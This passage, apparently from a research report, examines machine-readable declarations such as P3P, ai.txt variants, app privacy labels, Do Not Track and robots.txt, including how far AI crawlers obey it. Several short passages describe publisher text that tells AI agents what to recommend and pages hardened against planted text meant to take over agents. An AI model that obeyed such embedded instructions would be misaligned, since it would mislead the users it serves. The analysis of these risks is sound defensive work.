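Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, asked volunteers in Pittsburgh to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy online with their own credit cards. The researchers expected the sex toy to raise privacy concerns. Each item cost about $15. Participants received $45 and kept the goods and the change, so choosing a more expensive shop cost them money. To stop people from cancelling their orders, the researchers held back most of the payment until the goods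 had shipped.

The search results started with the cheapest shop, which had no P3P policy, followed by shops with low, medium and high privacy ratings at gradually higher prices. The researchers recruited until they had 48 complete responses, 16 in each of three groups. One group saw the results without ratings. Another saw each shop's privacy rating as a row of up to four green boxes. The third saw the same boxes but was told that they measured accessibility for people with impaired vision, which participants had rated as almost irrelevant to where they shopped.

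People who saw the privacy ratings paid an average of $15.23 for the batteries, 59 cents (about 4%) more than the $14.64 paid by the group that saw plain results. For the sex toy, the premium was 62 cents. According to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a press release for the study's journal version, 47.4% of those who saw the ratings bought their batteries from the high-privacy shop, compared with 5.6% of those who saw plain results. For the sex toy, the figures were 33.3% and 0%. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so people were responding to what the ratings meant, not to the green boxes themselves.

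Egelman, Tsai and Cranor (2009) followed this up with a study of when and where the ratings appeared. Cranor describes a version with 89 participants and four conditions, in which the researchers arranged with the shops for those with the best privacy policies to charge the most. Without ratings, most people again bought from the cheapest shop. The ratings had the most effect when people saw them in the search results, before visiting any shop. In the 2007 study, the ratings affected purchases of the sex toy no more than purchases of batteries, possibly because the high-privacy shops charged a larger premium for the toy. But in the later study, people paid more attention to the ratings when buying the sensitive item.

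These experiments are good evidence that some people will use a clear declaration, but they do not show how many would in ordinary life. The researchers had screened out the 12.5% of applicants who saw little privacy risk in online shopping. The merchants were unfamiliar, so participants had little else to judge them by. In the 2007 study the cheapest shop was also first on the list, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledged that people without ratings may have clicked the first result to finish quickly. The price differences were also small, and participants seemed willing to pay around 50 cents for privacy but not much more than a dollar.

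Nobody in the experiments could check whether the shops kept their promises. The ratings came from the shops' own P3P files, and the same software had given Wachovia the best possible rating based on a false file. The participants therefore paid the extra 59 cents for declarations that may not have matched what the shops did. Displaying declarations clearly increases what publishers gain from being believed, whether or not they are honest, so more of them will find it worthwhile to lie unless detection or penalties also increase.

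### Conditions for an informative declaration

Taken with the P3P record, the models suggest that a declaration about the publisher's own conduct is informative to the extent that:

1. The publisher knows what the file states and whether it is true.
2. The statement is specific enough for someone other than the publisher to find out whether it is true.
3. A publisher expects to lose more from a false statement, allowing for the chance of detection, than it would gain by being believed.
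4. Some publishers give unfavourable answers, so that a favourable one sets a publisher apart.
5. Readers, including software, do not treat an unanswered question as a favourable answer.
6. Readers see the declaration in time to act on it, and some of them do.

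## What do machine-readable AI usage policies say today?

By late 2026, there were more than a dozen formats for publishing machine-readable statements about AI. Some website owners used them to make requests of AI companies, but hardly anyone published declarations about their own conduct.

P3P had W3C's backing and a leading browser that acted on it. Most of the AI formats have neither, and several are one person's proposal. Their lack of backing is easy to miss because many are Internet-Drafts, working documents published for discussion by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. In *AI Content Disclosure Header*, Abaris (2026) proposed a short code that servers could send with a page to show whether AI had helped make it. Dogu Abaris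 is an individual contributor, but OODA Loop attributed the proposal to the IETF in its headline, *Internet Standards Body Proposes New Header Field Disclosing AI*.

### Organisations describing their own use of AI

The Human-First AI Web Standard comes closest to the bank's declaration about loan reviews. An organisation puts a plain-text file called `ai.txt` on its website, with lines such as `oversight: mandatory` and `employment: augment-not-replace`. Guido Mitschke started the project, and it is still essentially his proposal. Version 0.3.0 came out on 26 January 2026 as a request for comments, with an appeal for organisations to try it.

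Mitschke supplies a validator, a program that checks whether a file follows the format and uses only permitted values. The Human-First AI Web Standard also has a badge that sites can display to show support. The badge is just a picture and a link, so a site can display it without having an `ai.txt` file.

Sascha Deforth's AI Transparency Protocol (2026) covers only how much of a site's content AI produced. A publisher uploads a file that assigns each part of the site to a tier, from ATS-0 for content made entirely by people to ATS-5 for chatbots and other autonomous systems. Most tiers have a percentage range. ATS-2, for example, means AI contributed 26–50%. These ranges are more precise than anything in Mitschke's format, but they are hard to check. Readers cannot measure how much of a finished article came from a model, and an editor who buys articles from freelancers may not know either.

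A publisher using Deforth's format can also have its server send the line `AI-Transparency: article-50-compliant`, which refers to the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act. The AI Transparency Protocol website advertises the package with the slogan "One JSON File. Five Minutes. Compliant." (JSON is a common text format for data.) No publisher would announce that it broke the rules, so the line shows only that somebody added it.

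The Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the AI Declaration Format, which developers of research software use to record how AI contributed to a project. The centre built it because scientists who download a dataset or review a colleague's code cannot tell which parts a model produced, which makes results harder to reproduce and code harder to maintain. According to AI Declaration, the project's website, developers can have their systems check the file automatically whenever they change the code. The check covers the file's form and does not verify who wrote the code. But developers have less reason to lie here than P3P's publishers had, because they and their colleagues are the file's main users.

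Accuracy has not been prominent in discussions of what a good format needs. The International Science Council's *WCRI AI Disclosure preparatory reading* (2026), a consultation on disclosing AI use in research, lists six desirable features, including ease of use, a fixed structure and machine-readability. None of the six is that readers can check whether a disclosure is accurate, though the council invited people to add to the list.

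The written policies that such files would summarise consist largely of rules for staff. Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025), in *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, compared policies from European news organisations and universities. The policies commonly require a person to review what an AI system produces and require people to declare when they have used one. The researchers concluded that organisations cannot currently detect breaches of their policies, particularly undisclosed use of AI. An organisation can therefore truthfully publish that it has a rule without knowing whether its staff follow it. Many organisations have no public policy to summarise. Kaffee and colleagues checked 27 universities and discarded 17 that had no public guidelines on AI.

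### Testing one declaration field by field

The table goes through the example file that Mitschke offers to publishers.

| Field and value | What would make it false | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| `stance: human-first` | Nothing definite | Nobody |
| `employment: augment-not-replace` | The organisation gives work to AI and dismisses the people who did it | Staff and unions, if they could show that AI was the reason |
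| `oversight: mandatory` | An AI system operates without oversight or, on a weaker reading, the organisation has no rule requiring oversight | Staff, and occasionally a customer |
| `refusal-policy`, listing mass surveillance and political coercion | The organisation uses AI for either purpose, or helps someone else to | Staff, business partners and journalists |
| `policy-url`, a link to the written policy | The link is dead or leads to something else | Anyone, including a program |

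No fact about a company would settle whether it is "human-first", so a company can use the phrase in the stance field regardless of what it does. Grossman's example of a doctor who calls himself the best in the world has the same problem.

A declaration in the employment field can be false, but people would disagree about whether it is in the cases they care about. A publisher that stops replacing translators who retire has not dismissed anyone, but it may have no translators in ten years. It could argue that its remaining staff are better equipped than before.

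The oversight field matters most to someone like the loan applicant, but it is ambiguous. `mandatory` might mean that the organisation has a rule or that people actually follow it. The line also does not specify which AI systems it covers or what counts as oversight. A bank could defend using the word whether a member of staff approves every refusal or a manager looks at a monthly chart of refusal rates.

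The core meaning of the refusal field is fairly clear, though people will argue about when surveillance becomes "mass". Its value depends on who publishes it. A declared refusal to take part in mass surveillance is more informative from a company that makes facial recognition cameras than from a bakery, which nobody would suspect of taking part, but the camera company also has more reason to mislead.

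The link is the only part of the file that a program can fully check. It also gives researchers a written policy to compare with the file, as Cranor and colleagues did for P3P.

Comparing Human-First files with written policies would probably reveal far fewer contradictions than it did for P3P, which made companies answer specific questions. Few written policies could contradict `human-first`, so a study might find hardly any errors even if the files were inaccurate.

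The bank could make its oversight claim testable by declaring that an employee with the power to reverse the decision reads every refused application before the letter goes out. A single refusal sent without this review would make the declaration false, and a member of the lending team could expose it. A declaration about loans is no use to a hospital or a newspaper, so a format this specific would need separate vocabularies for different industries.

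Copying is also likely to be a problem. A website owner who pastes in Mitschke's example and changes only the link has promised mandatory oversight and an employment policy, possibly without asking anyone who runs the company's AI systems. The validator should accept the file because it follows the format. Thousands of sites got their P3P policies in much the same way.

### What "verifiable" means in the new drafts

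Several of these projects advertise their files as verifiable or easy to verify. Thom Vaughan of the Common Crawl Foundation, which archives the web, has tried to define such words more carefully. Vaughan (2026), in *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, separates five properties that people often lump together:

- A file is parseable if every program that reads it correctly recovers the same structure.
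- It is interpretable if its terms have published definitions that software can look up, so that two programs give a term the same meaning.
- It is discoverable if a program can find it from the web address of the content it concerns.
- It is actionable if it settles the decision a particular program has to make, without a person stepping in.
- It is verifiable if a program can establish that it came from someone entitled to make the statement and that nobody has altered it.

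Vaughan's paper is an individual's Internet-Draft, dated 24 July 2026, and he wrote it mainly with usage requests and legal terms in mind. He warns that publishers will claim machine-readability based on whichever property is easiest to provide, usually parseability. For example, if a company pastes its terms of service into a JSON file, any program can read the file without error, but it will get a block of legal prose that it cannot act on.

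His definition of "verifiable" covers a file's origin and integrity but not its truth. For a usage request, that is nearly all a reader needs. If a reader can confirm that a newspaper published a file asking AI companies not to train on its articles, the reader knows what the newspaper asked for. For a declaration about conduct, the reader also needs to know whether it is true. Vaughan discusses C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed records to images and other files, and notes that a signature proves who made a claim but not whether the claim is true. A bank could sign a false statement about its loan reviews, and software would still confirm that the signature was genuine.

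P3P shows that the five properties guarantee little about conduct. The O'Reilly string was parseable and interpretable, arrived with the cookie it described, and determined how Internet Explorer treated that cookie. Vaughan also recognises a weak form of verifiability, since only someone who controls a website can put a file at a fixed address on it. Wachovia's P3P file was verifiable in this sense but still false.

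Files that were accurate when written can also go out of date. Nabanita De points out in *From privacy policies to machine-readable governance* that companies write privacy policies at one point in time, while the systems they describe keep changing. De founded a company called Privacy License, so she may have a commercial interest in the problem, but her point applies at least as much to AI systems, which companies replace often.

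Vaughan argues that an AI company should not ignore a request merely because it lacks a signature. This is sensible for requests, because honouring a forged one usually does little harm. It would be a poor default for conduct declarations, because an applicant who relies on an unsupported `oversight: mandatory` may not bother to appeal, and would lose almost nothing by disregarding it.

### AI developers and agent operators

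AI developers publish their usage policies as prose. Many also publish "model cards" describing how they trained and tested a system, but *AI System Disclosures*, a report by the American telecommunications agency NTIA, found that these voluntary documents vary widely in breadth and depth. Google's card for PaLM 2, an earlier language model, gave few details of the model's training data. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes work on common standards for such documentation, partly in response to new EU duties.

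*Open Ethics Transparency Protocol* (Lukianets, 2026) is the most developed proposal for publishing this kind of information in code. A software vendor would fill in a form about its data collection and automated decisions and publish the result as a file on its website. A company that builds the vendor's product into its own could then fetch the file. The ninth revision, an experimental proposal from one person, appeared in January 2026 and was due to expire on 1 August.

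Lukianets requires each disclosure to carry a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it. He calls this a signature, but a hash alone shows only that the text is unchanged, not who wrote it. He makes outside verification of the contents optional and concedes that false disclosures are hard to deal with in general. In his example file, the vendor labels its data and source code `open` and its decision-making `restricted`, but the fields for describing its actual practice in each area are blank.

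AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on the web for a user, would use a different sort of file. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools, and a draft proposal would let a tool's operator publish a "server card" listing what the tool does and how to connect to it. These cards should be fairly reliable without enforcement. If a card lists a search function that doesn't exist, the first agent that tries to use it will fail, and the operator will lose a user it wanted. A false statement about how the operator handles users' data would not cause such a failure.

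Abdel Fane's `ai-safety.txt` is for websites that agents visit. Fane (2026), in *The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration*, an individual's draft dated 22 July 2026, defines three yes-or-no claims:

| Claim | What the publisher asserts | Could an agent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| `AI-Safe` | It wrote or reviewed the content, and does not intend to harm agents | Hardly, since it depends on intent |
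| `Injection-Protected` | It has hardened its pages against planted text that tries to take control of an agent | Partly, but the draft sets no level of protection |
| `Consistent-Rendering` | It shows agents the same content as people | Yes, by fetching a page in both guises and comparing |

The last claim is the best-designed conduct declaration among these formats. It is specific and easy to check, and Fane recommends treating a mismatch as a strong warning. The check is imperfect because advertisements or personalisation change many pages between visits, and a dishonest site might learn to recognise the test.

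### Site owners making requests

Since 1994, websites have used a file called `robots.txt` to tell automated visitors which pages they may fetch. It can keep a crawler out but cannot specify what an AI company may do with a page it already has. Several other formats are meant to specify this.

The IETF's AI Preferences working group has the strongest institutional backing. Its 19 August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines only two categories of use, `train-ai` and `search`. Search must link to the original and does not include generating summaries. A publisher that allows search also allows companies to train models on its pages, provided those models are used only for search. Keller and Thomson leave it entirely to recipients to decide whether to follow a preference, and they warn that the text does not yet reflect a consensus of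 the group.

The group has postponed its August 2025 deadline by a year (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*). Minutes published in March show that members had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary but made little progress between meetings (IETF, 2026). A second draft defines where a site would put its preferences. According to *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026) by Lumar, a company that audits websites, that draft had lapsed by 22 August and nobody had deployed the format.

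Content Signals, from the internet services company Cloudflare, has spread much further. It adds a line to `robots.txt` with separate answers about search, AI training and the use of a page as input to an AI system's answers. Industry groups and individuals have proposed others:

- A W3C community group's TDMRep is a one-question file for reserving rights over text and data mining. Vaughan thinks its narrowness is the point of its success.
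- AUDP's *The permission layer the web needs for AI* presents `ai-policy.json`, with which a site can allow or deny AI training, or ask for payment. The project supplies sample code for AI companies but names none that runs it.
- A2WF Community Group is drafting `siteai.json`, which would tell agents whether they may submit forms, make purchases or book appointments on a site.
- Data Licenses' *IAB Tech Lab CoMP* describes an advertising-industry project for machine-readable licence terms, which opened for public comment on 10 March 2026. It assumes that publishers can also block crawlers that have not agreed to the terms.

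The name `ai.txt` is particularly confusing because several different proposals use it. Besides Mitschke, the company Spawning has used it since 2023 for opting out of AI training. AIP-1's *Artificial Intelligence Preference Protocol* (2026) uses it for requests about training and summaries, and offers a "compliant" badge that publishers award themselves. Cardillo's *AI.TXT* (2026), an individual's Internet-Draft, adds licences and rules for particular companies' crawlers. Li, Song and colleagues' *ai.txt* (2025) proposes a small programming language for writing such rules. Lumar's *ai.txt* (2026) describes another version, which covers how AI systems should credit a site.

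Mitschke's, Spawning's and AIP-1's files all use the same address, so a site can publish only one of them. A program that finds a file there has to determine whether the publisher is describing itself or making a request. In Vaughan's terms, the file is discoverable, but a program cannot reliably tell which vocabulary defines its meaning.

Most of the newer formats avoid P3P's mistake of treating silence as a favourable answer. In the IETF draft, a missing preference is "unknown", and Fane forbids agents to infer a value for a missing field. Drupal's *Machine readable*, documentation for AI labels in a popular website-building program, explains that its developers abandoned a code in which 0 meant that a page needed no label, because readers could not tell whether somebody had assessed the page and found it exempt or nobody had checked it. Cardillo still assigns defaults, but for AI training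 the default is "deny".

### How many sites publish them

*Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, by Jesus and Morrison, reports Cloudflare's 2026 scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, which left out categories such as advertising servers. Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, has counted files on more than 3 million sites since June 2025.

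| File | Measured use |
|---|---|
| `robots.txt` | 78% of Cloudflare's sample |
| Content Signals | 4% of Cloudflare's sample |
| MCP server cards and API catalogues (lists of a site's programming interfaces), together | Fewer than 15 sites in Cloudflare's sample |
| `llms.txt` | 36,120 sites in Originality.ai's sample, May 2026 |
| `ai.txt`, all versions | 397 sites in Originality.ai's sample, May 2026 |

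The 397 `ai.txt` files amount to about one site in 7,500, and Lumar notes that most are of Spawning's type. At most a couple of hundred sites in the sample could therefore have had a Human-First file, and the real number is probably far smaller. The number of `ai.txt` files has grown rapidly, from only four in June 2025, by the figures in PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* (2026).

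`llms.txt` is a guide that points AI systems to a site's most useful pages, not a declaration of conduct or a request, but its record shows that a file can spread without being read. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* examined websites that use the company's traffic-measurement service. According to Common Crawl, 28% of them had the file, and no program or person requested 97% of those files during the month of the study. The 28% share is much higher than in Originality.ai's sample, probably because customers of a search-marketing company are more interested in such files. Ahrefs attributes the file's spread to speculation that AI platforms would reward it, so the hope of a reward was enough to get tens of thousands of sites to publish one.

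### Who would act on the files?

No major browser is known to treat a site differently because of what it declares about its use of AI. Without a browser that acts on these files, as Internet Explorer did with privacy declarations, publishers have little reason to publish them or to lie in them. Originality.ai's *LLMs.txt Tracking Study and Live Dashboard* attributes the slow adoption of `ai.txt` and similar files to the lack of any good reason to use them.

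Purchasing systems are the readers most likely to change this. Under Lukianets's protocol, a company's software would collect disclosures from all its suppliers and apply a "weakest link" rule, which counts a product as high-risk if any component is. A supplier that honestly disclosed a high risk would make every customer's product count as high-risk, and customers could switch to a competitor that disclosed a low one. Internet Explorer's filter penalized honest sites in a similar way, though they lost cookies rather than sales. The protocol improves on P3P by identifying suppliers that disclose nothing, but this also adds to the pressure to publish something.

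Cloudflare offers websites a small reward for declaring an AI usage policy. Its Agent Readiness tool gives them a score out of 100, partly for publishing files such as Content Signals. In Search Engine Journal's *All You Need to Know About Cloudflare's Agent Readiness Score*, a site owner reports gaining eight points just by adding the Content Signals lines. For each failed check, Cloudflare also supplies a prompt that the owner can give an AI coding agent to make the change.

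An owner who accepts whatever the agent writes in a usage request may publish a preference she does not hold, but the harm is limited because the request makes no claims about her own conduct. If the score ever included a file like Mitschke's, coding agents would fill in `oversight: mandatory` for companies without any information about their practices. The P3P equivalent was a programmer pasting in a string from a support page, but an agent would be much faster.

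Regulators could also use such files. Deforth promises that EU audit tools will be able to validate his file automatically, but checking a file against its format would only catch errors such as a misspelt tier, not show whether the declared tier is true. Whether the law penalizes false declarations is a separate question.

The case for a special format for software is also weaker than it was in 2002, because a language model can now read a long policy in seconds. Vaughan rejects using language models this way for web crawlers, arguing that a model may misreport the terms, that a publisher could write text to manipulate the model, and that nobody can check its readings across billions of pages.

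His objections are weaker for a purchasing department with 40 suppliers, where a person can check the passages the model relied on. For such a department, the main benefit of a fixed format would be making suppliers answer questions they would rather skip, as P3P did with data retention. Mitschke's format is too vague to do that.

AI agents that act for users may become the most important readers of these policies, and publishers have started writing for them. Deforth's AI Transparency Protocol includes a summary for AI systems that instructs them to recommend the protocol as the "simplest and fastest solution" when a user asks about the EU rules. An agent that followed such instructions would be easier to fool than Internet Explorer, which applied its own filter.

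Fane forbids agents to lower their defences solely because a site declares itself safe, and advises them to look for independent evidence. This removes most of the reward for lying, but also most of the reward for publishing the file. A site with nothing to hide would have a reason to publish one only if agents gave extra weight to claims they had checked, or were more suspicious of sites without a file.

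## Did later machine-readable declarations do better than P3P?

P3P may have been a special case, an awkward early code that only one major browser supported. Later schemes help test this. Apple and Google make app developers publish privacy labels, which are conduct declarations like P3P's. Do Not Track carries usage requests from web users to websites, and `robots.txt` carries them from websites to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In `ads.txt`, publishers list the companies allowed to sell their advertising space, so buyers can check whether a seller is authorized.

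### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple introduced its privacy labels in December 2020. The developer declares which of 32 kinds of data an app collects and which of six purposes the data are used for, and customers see the answers in the App Store before downloading the app. Google Play's version, the Data Safety section, took effect in July 2022. Developers in both stores fill in a form with fixed questions, so they can't publish a misspelt token or a made-up word.

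The stores also collected far more declarations than P3P did. *Because I didn't touch these* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found voluntary labels on only 2.7% of iPhone apps in 2021. But Apple could require a label when a developer submitted a new app or an update. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022), which followed more than 1.6 million apps, found labels on 70.1% of them nearly two years after the launch. Full P3P policies never appeared on much more than 3.5% of the 100,000 most visited websites.

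Apple could make developers answer, but their answers were not necessarily true. Of the labelled apps, 41.8% had the label "Data Not Collected". *Longitudinal Analysis* suggests that many developers chose this label because they had to choose something, though it did not test the apps.

Neither store guarantees that the answers are accurate. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that Apple says it has not verified them. Google reviews the form but tells developers that "you alone are responsible" for its accuracy, and says it may take action if it learns of a discrepancy. A developer who publishes a false label therefore risks little unless someone else finds and reports the error.

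Researchers can test these labels in a way that nobody tested P3P. They run an app on a real device, record what it sends over the internet and compare that with the label. The main studies reached very different totals:

| Study | Apps tested | What counted as a discrepancy | Apps with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | 5,102 iPhone apps, chosen partly because they looked suspect | Data sent without a declaration, or for purposes the developer had not declared | 67% |
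| Arkalakis and colleagues, 2024 | Almost 5,000 Android apps | Undeclared data that the app read or sent | 81% |
| Moran and colleagues, 2026 | 2,441 Android apps from the Spanish Google Play store | Undeclared identifiers and similar data sent during a five-minute run | 7.7% |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2026 | 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset | Data sent in up to 20 minutes and missing from the label, the privacy policy or a third file described below | 58% |

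Different definitions explain much of the spread. In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) counted data that an app read on the phone, even if the app never sent the data anywhere. Google asks developers to declare only data that leave the device and exempts several kinds of transfer, including those to companies that process data for the developer and those a user has agreed to. Arkalakis and colleagues call these exemptions loopholes. Some of the apps in their 81% may have followed Google's rules as written, but the researchers also found undeclared sharing in 43.1% of apps.

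The lowest figure is probably too low. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) could match network traffic to only a few of the label's categories. They could compare traffic with privacy policies for more categories, and there they found omissions in 22.5% of the apps. Five minutes is also a short time in which to catch an app sending data. The error rate for ordinary apps is therefore uncertain, but these studies suggest that it is not small.

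Labels that are often false can still carry some information. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps, according to *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023). Developers of 22.2% of the apps claimed to collect no data, yet 68.6% of those apps sent data to a known tracking company the first time the researchers opened them. Among apps whose developers declared some collection, the figure was 91.4%. By these numbers, reading "no data collected" should lower a customer's estimate of the chance of such contact from about 86% to 69%, but a customer who took the label literally would still be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

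#### Why the labels were wrong

Many developers did not know what their own apps did. Apps usually contain ready-made code from other companies for measuring use, showing advertisements or taking payments, and this code collects data too. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of the discrepancies to such code and the rest to the apps' own code. Xiao and colleagues found that 14 of the 18 suppliers they checked gave developers incomplete, wrong or vague advice about filling in the label. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations from 76 apps but did not advise developers to declare location data, so a developer who followed its advice would have published a false label. A company that buys an AI system from a vendor and describes it in a public file could easily be in the same position.

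Developers' ignorance is only part of the explanation. Many of the developers whom Alsahdi and colleagues surveyed or interviewed valued the label as a way to market their app as respectful of privacy. The forms also leave room for interpretation. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) found that some developers declared too much and others too little, and attributed this partly to Google's form, which has no separate category for data that other companies' code collects. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores, which found that 60% had inconsistent labels. Some of the inconsistency must come from the stores' different definitions.

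The labels shared two other faults with P3P. Developers rarely updated them. Of the 926,240 apps that Alsahdi and colleagues followed from 2021 to 2024, only 51,364 changed their label. Most of the changes disclosed more data collection, which suggests that earlier labels had often been too favourable. Developers also tended to disclose practices in prose that they left out of the fixed-format label. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared labels with privacy policies for 6,051 Android apps and found at least one inconsistency in over 90% of them, mostly practices missing from the label. The language model they used to read the policies may have made mistakes, and some of the omissions may be harmless because lawyers often write policies to cover things that an app might do one day.

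#### A file for Apple's software

Apple also requires a declaration that customers do not see, called the privacy manifest. Since May 2024, developers must include this file in their apps for the store's automated review. Apple's software reads the manifest much as Internet Explorer read compact policies, and the manifest is the closest modern counterpart to those policies in these studies.

The newest study, *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026), covers manifests as well as labels and policies. Because Apple gives outsiders no way to automate tests on the Vision Pro, the researchers built a Bluetooth device that acted as a mouse and keyboard and clicked through each app. They found manifests in only 84 of the 324 apps, and 41 of the 84 were wrong. In 23 of the 41, the developer had declared no tracking, but the app sent data to known tracking domains, such as those of Mixpanel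 and DoubleClick.

All 84 developers had given reasons for using certain system functions, but only 30 had listed any kinds of data their apps collected. Xiong and colleagues concluded that most developers treated the manifest as a compliance formality.

When the researchers sent Apple their findings, the company reproduced them. The researchers also found contact details for 119 developers, of whom ten replied and two agreed to refine their declarations. Others pointed to their suppliers' documentation or disputed the classifications. Some of these disputes were reasonable, such as whether a token that records which advertisement led to a download counts as a device identifier. Apple could evidently run such tests itself, on many more apps than a university team can. Without them, a wrong manifest could get past its review much as a false compact policy got past Internet Explorer.

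### Do Not Track

Do Not Track let browsers tell sites what the user wanted, whereas P3P had sites tell browsers what they did with data. The browser added a short line to every request for a page, and *Web Tracking* (2015) reports that all the main browsers adopted this signal. A site could also declare its own conduct by sending back a line stating whether and how it honoured the request, but no technology or law could make it send that reply or honour the request.

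Browser makers had little to lose by sending the Do Not Track signal, but trackers stood to lose money by obeying it. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) searched websites' privacy policies for the phrase "do not track" and found it in 8% of them. The share that promised to obey the signal was lower, because about 15% of the occurrences were unrelated to it, as in "we do not track users", and some of the rest may have mentioned it only to say that the company ignored it.

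Twitter, the largest company to have honoured the signal, had recently stopped. The data company Lotame had the policy closest to the spirit of the scheme, in the study's view, but it honoured requests from every browser except Internet Explorer. Microsoft had switched the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers argued that a default did not show what the user wanted.

A company that ignored the Do Not Track signal lost nothing, because users could not see what happened to their data on its servers. *An Automated Approach* calls such commitments difficult to audit. W3C closed the working group in January 2019 without finishing the standard, and Apple removed the setting from Safari that year.

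European data protection bodies wanted the law to make compliance obligatory. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) makes the same recommendation and adds that companies should treat users who have set no preference as having refused tracking. Wright, Esteves and Zhao (2024) write in *Me want cookie!* that Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track, has caught on in California because state law backs it.

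### How AI crawlers treat `robots.txt`

Website owners now widely use `robots.txt` to block AI companies' crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites completely blocked OpenAI's GPTBot in August and September 2025, and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. A small but growing number of sites explicitly invite AI crawlers, according to a study cited in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

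Crawlers do not have to obey `robots.txt`. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. The researchers, at Duke University, had traffic records from 36 of its websites. On one busy site, they used four versions of `robots.txt` for two weeks each. The first was the ordinary version, which kept crawlers out of a few pages and served as a baseline. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third allowed them into only one section of the site, and the fourth banned them from all of it. At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines.

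Kim and colleagues scored each crawler by the share of its requests, or of the gaps between them, that the rule allowed. Averaged over nine categories of crawler, the scores were 62% for the delay, 31% for the single section and 26% for the ban, so crawlers obeyed less as the rules became stricter. The scores for seven AI crawlers, however, vary enormously:

| Crawler | Operator | Operator promised to obey | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
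|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Four of the five crawlers whose operators had promised to obey complied perfectly with a full ban, the rule site owners care about most. The fifth, Applebot, appeared to violate the ban but may have done nothing wrong. Under Apple's rule, Applebot follows the instructions for Google's crawler when a file does not mention Applebot, and the university had exempted Google's crawler from the ban.

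The delay scores mean little, since many crawlers already left more than 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to. The low average for the ban is largely due to general-purpose tools that anyone can run. Browsers running without a screen, which scrapers often use, scored 1%.

The method probably also understates compliance, because the researchers dropped crawlers with fewer than five visits under any version of the file, which would exclude a crawler that obeyed the ban by staying away. However, the study covered one university's site in early 2025, and the site's existing defences may already have blocked some of the worst offenders.

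A smaller test that Kim and colleagues describe gave a similar result. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited the test site, the six whose operators had promised to obey the file did so, and Bytespider, whose operator had made no promise, did not. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier work finding that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file, while AI bots as a whole comply only moderately.

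The big AI companies had no more legal duty to comply than advertisers had with Do Not Track. The most likely reason for the difference is that a site owner can see from server records which pages GPTBot fetched, complain publicly and block it, while Twitter's users could see nothing comparable.

But this works only if a crawler uses its real name. As *terms.txt* (2026) points out, a website cannot tell from `robots.txt` whether a program calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot. For each of 18 well-known crawler names, Kim and colleagues found some requests from unexpected networks, a possible sign of impostors. The numbers were mostly tiny, such as 33 of the 9,103 requests in Googlebot's name. Crawlers may also miss a change to the file, since fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week.

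Server records show that a crawler fetched a page, but not whether the company then used the page for training, which is what the newer AI preference formats address. A site that allows the visit but forbids training is no better able to detect a breach than a user who sent Do Not Track.

### Sellers of advertising space

Most online advertising space changes hands in automated auctions, through chains of intermediaries. A fraudster could offer space on a well-known newspaper's website without having any connection to the newspaper, then show the advertisements on a worthless site or not at all. The IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards body, introduced `ads.txt` in 2017 in response to this trick, which is known as domain spoofing. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) describes how the file should prevent it:

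1. A publisher puts a text file on its website listing the seller accounts that may sell its space.
2. A seller offers a buyer space on that website.
3. The buyer's software looks up the website's file and compares the seller's account with the list.
4. If the account is not on the list, the buyer should refuse the offer.

According to *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), buyers make this comparison in real time, before deciding whether to bid. They also consult a record of the supply chain sent with each offer, and `sellers.json`, in which each intermediary lists the publishers and sellers it works with.

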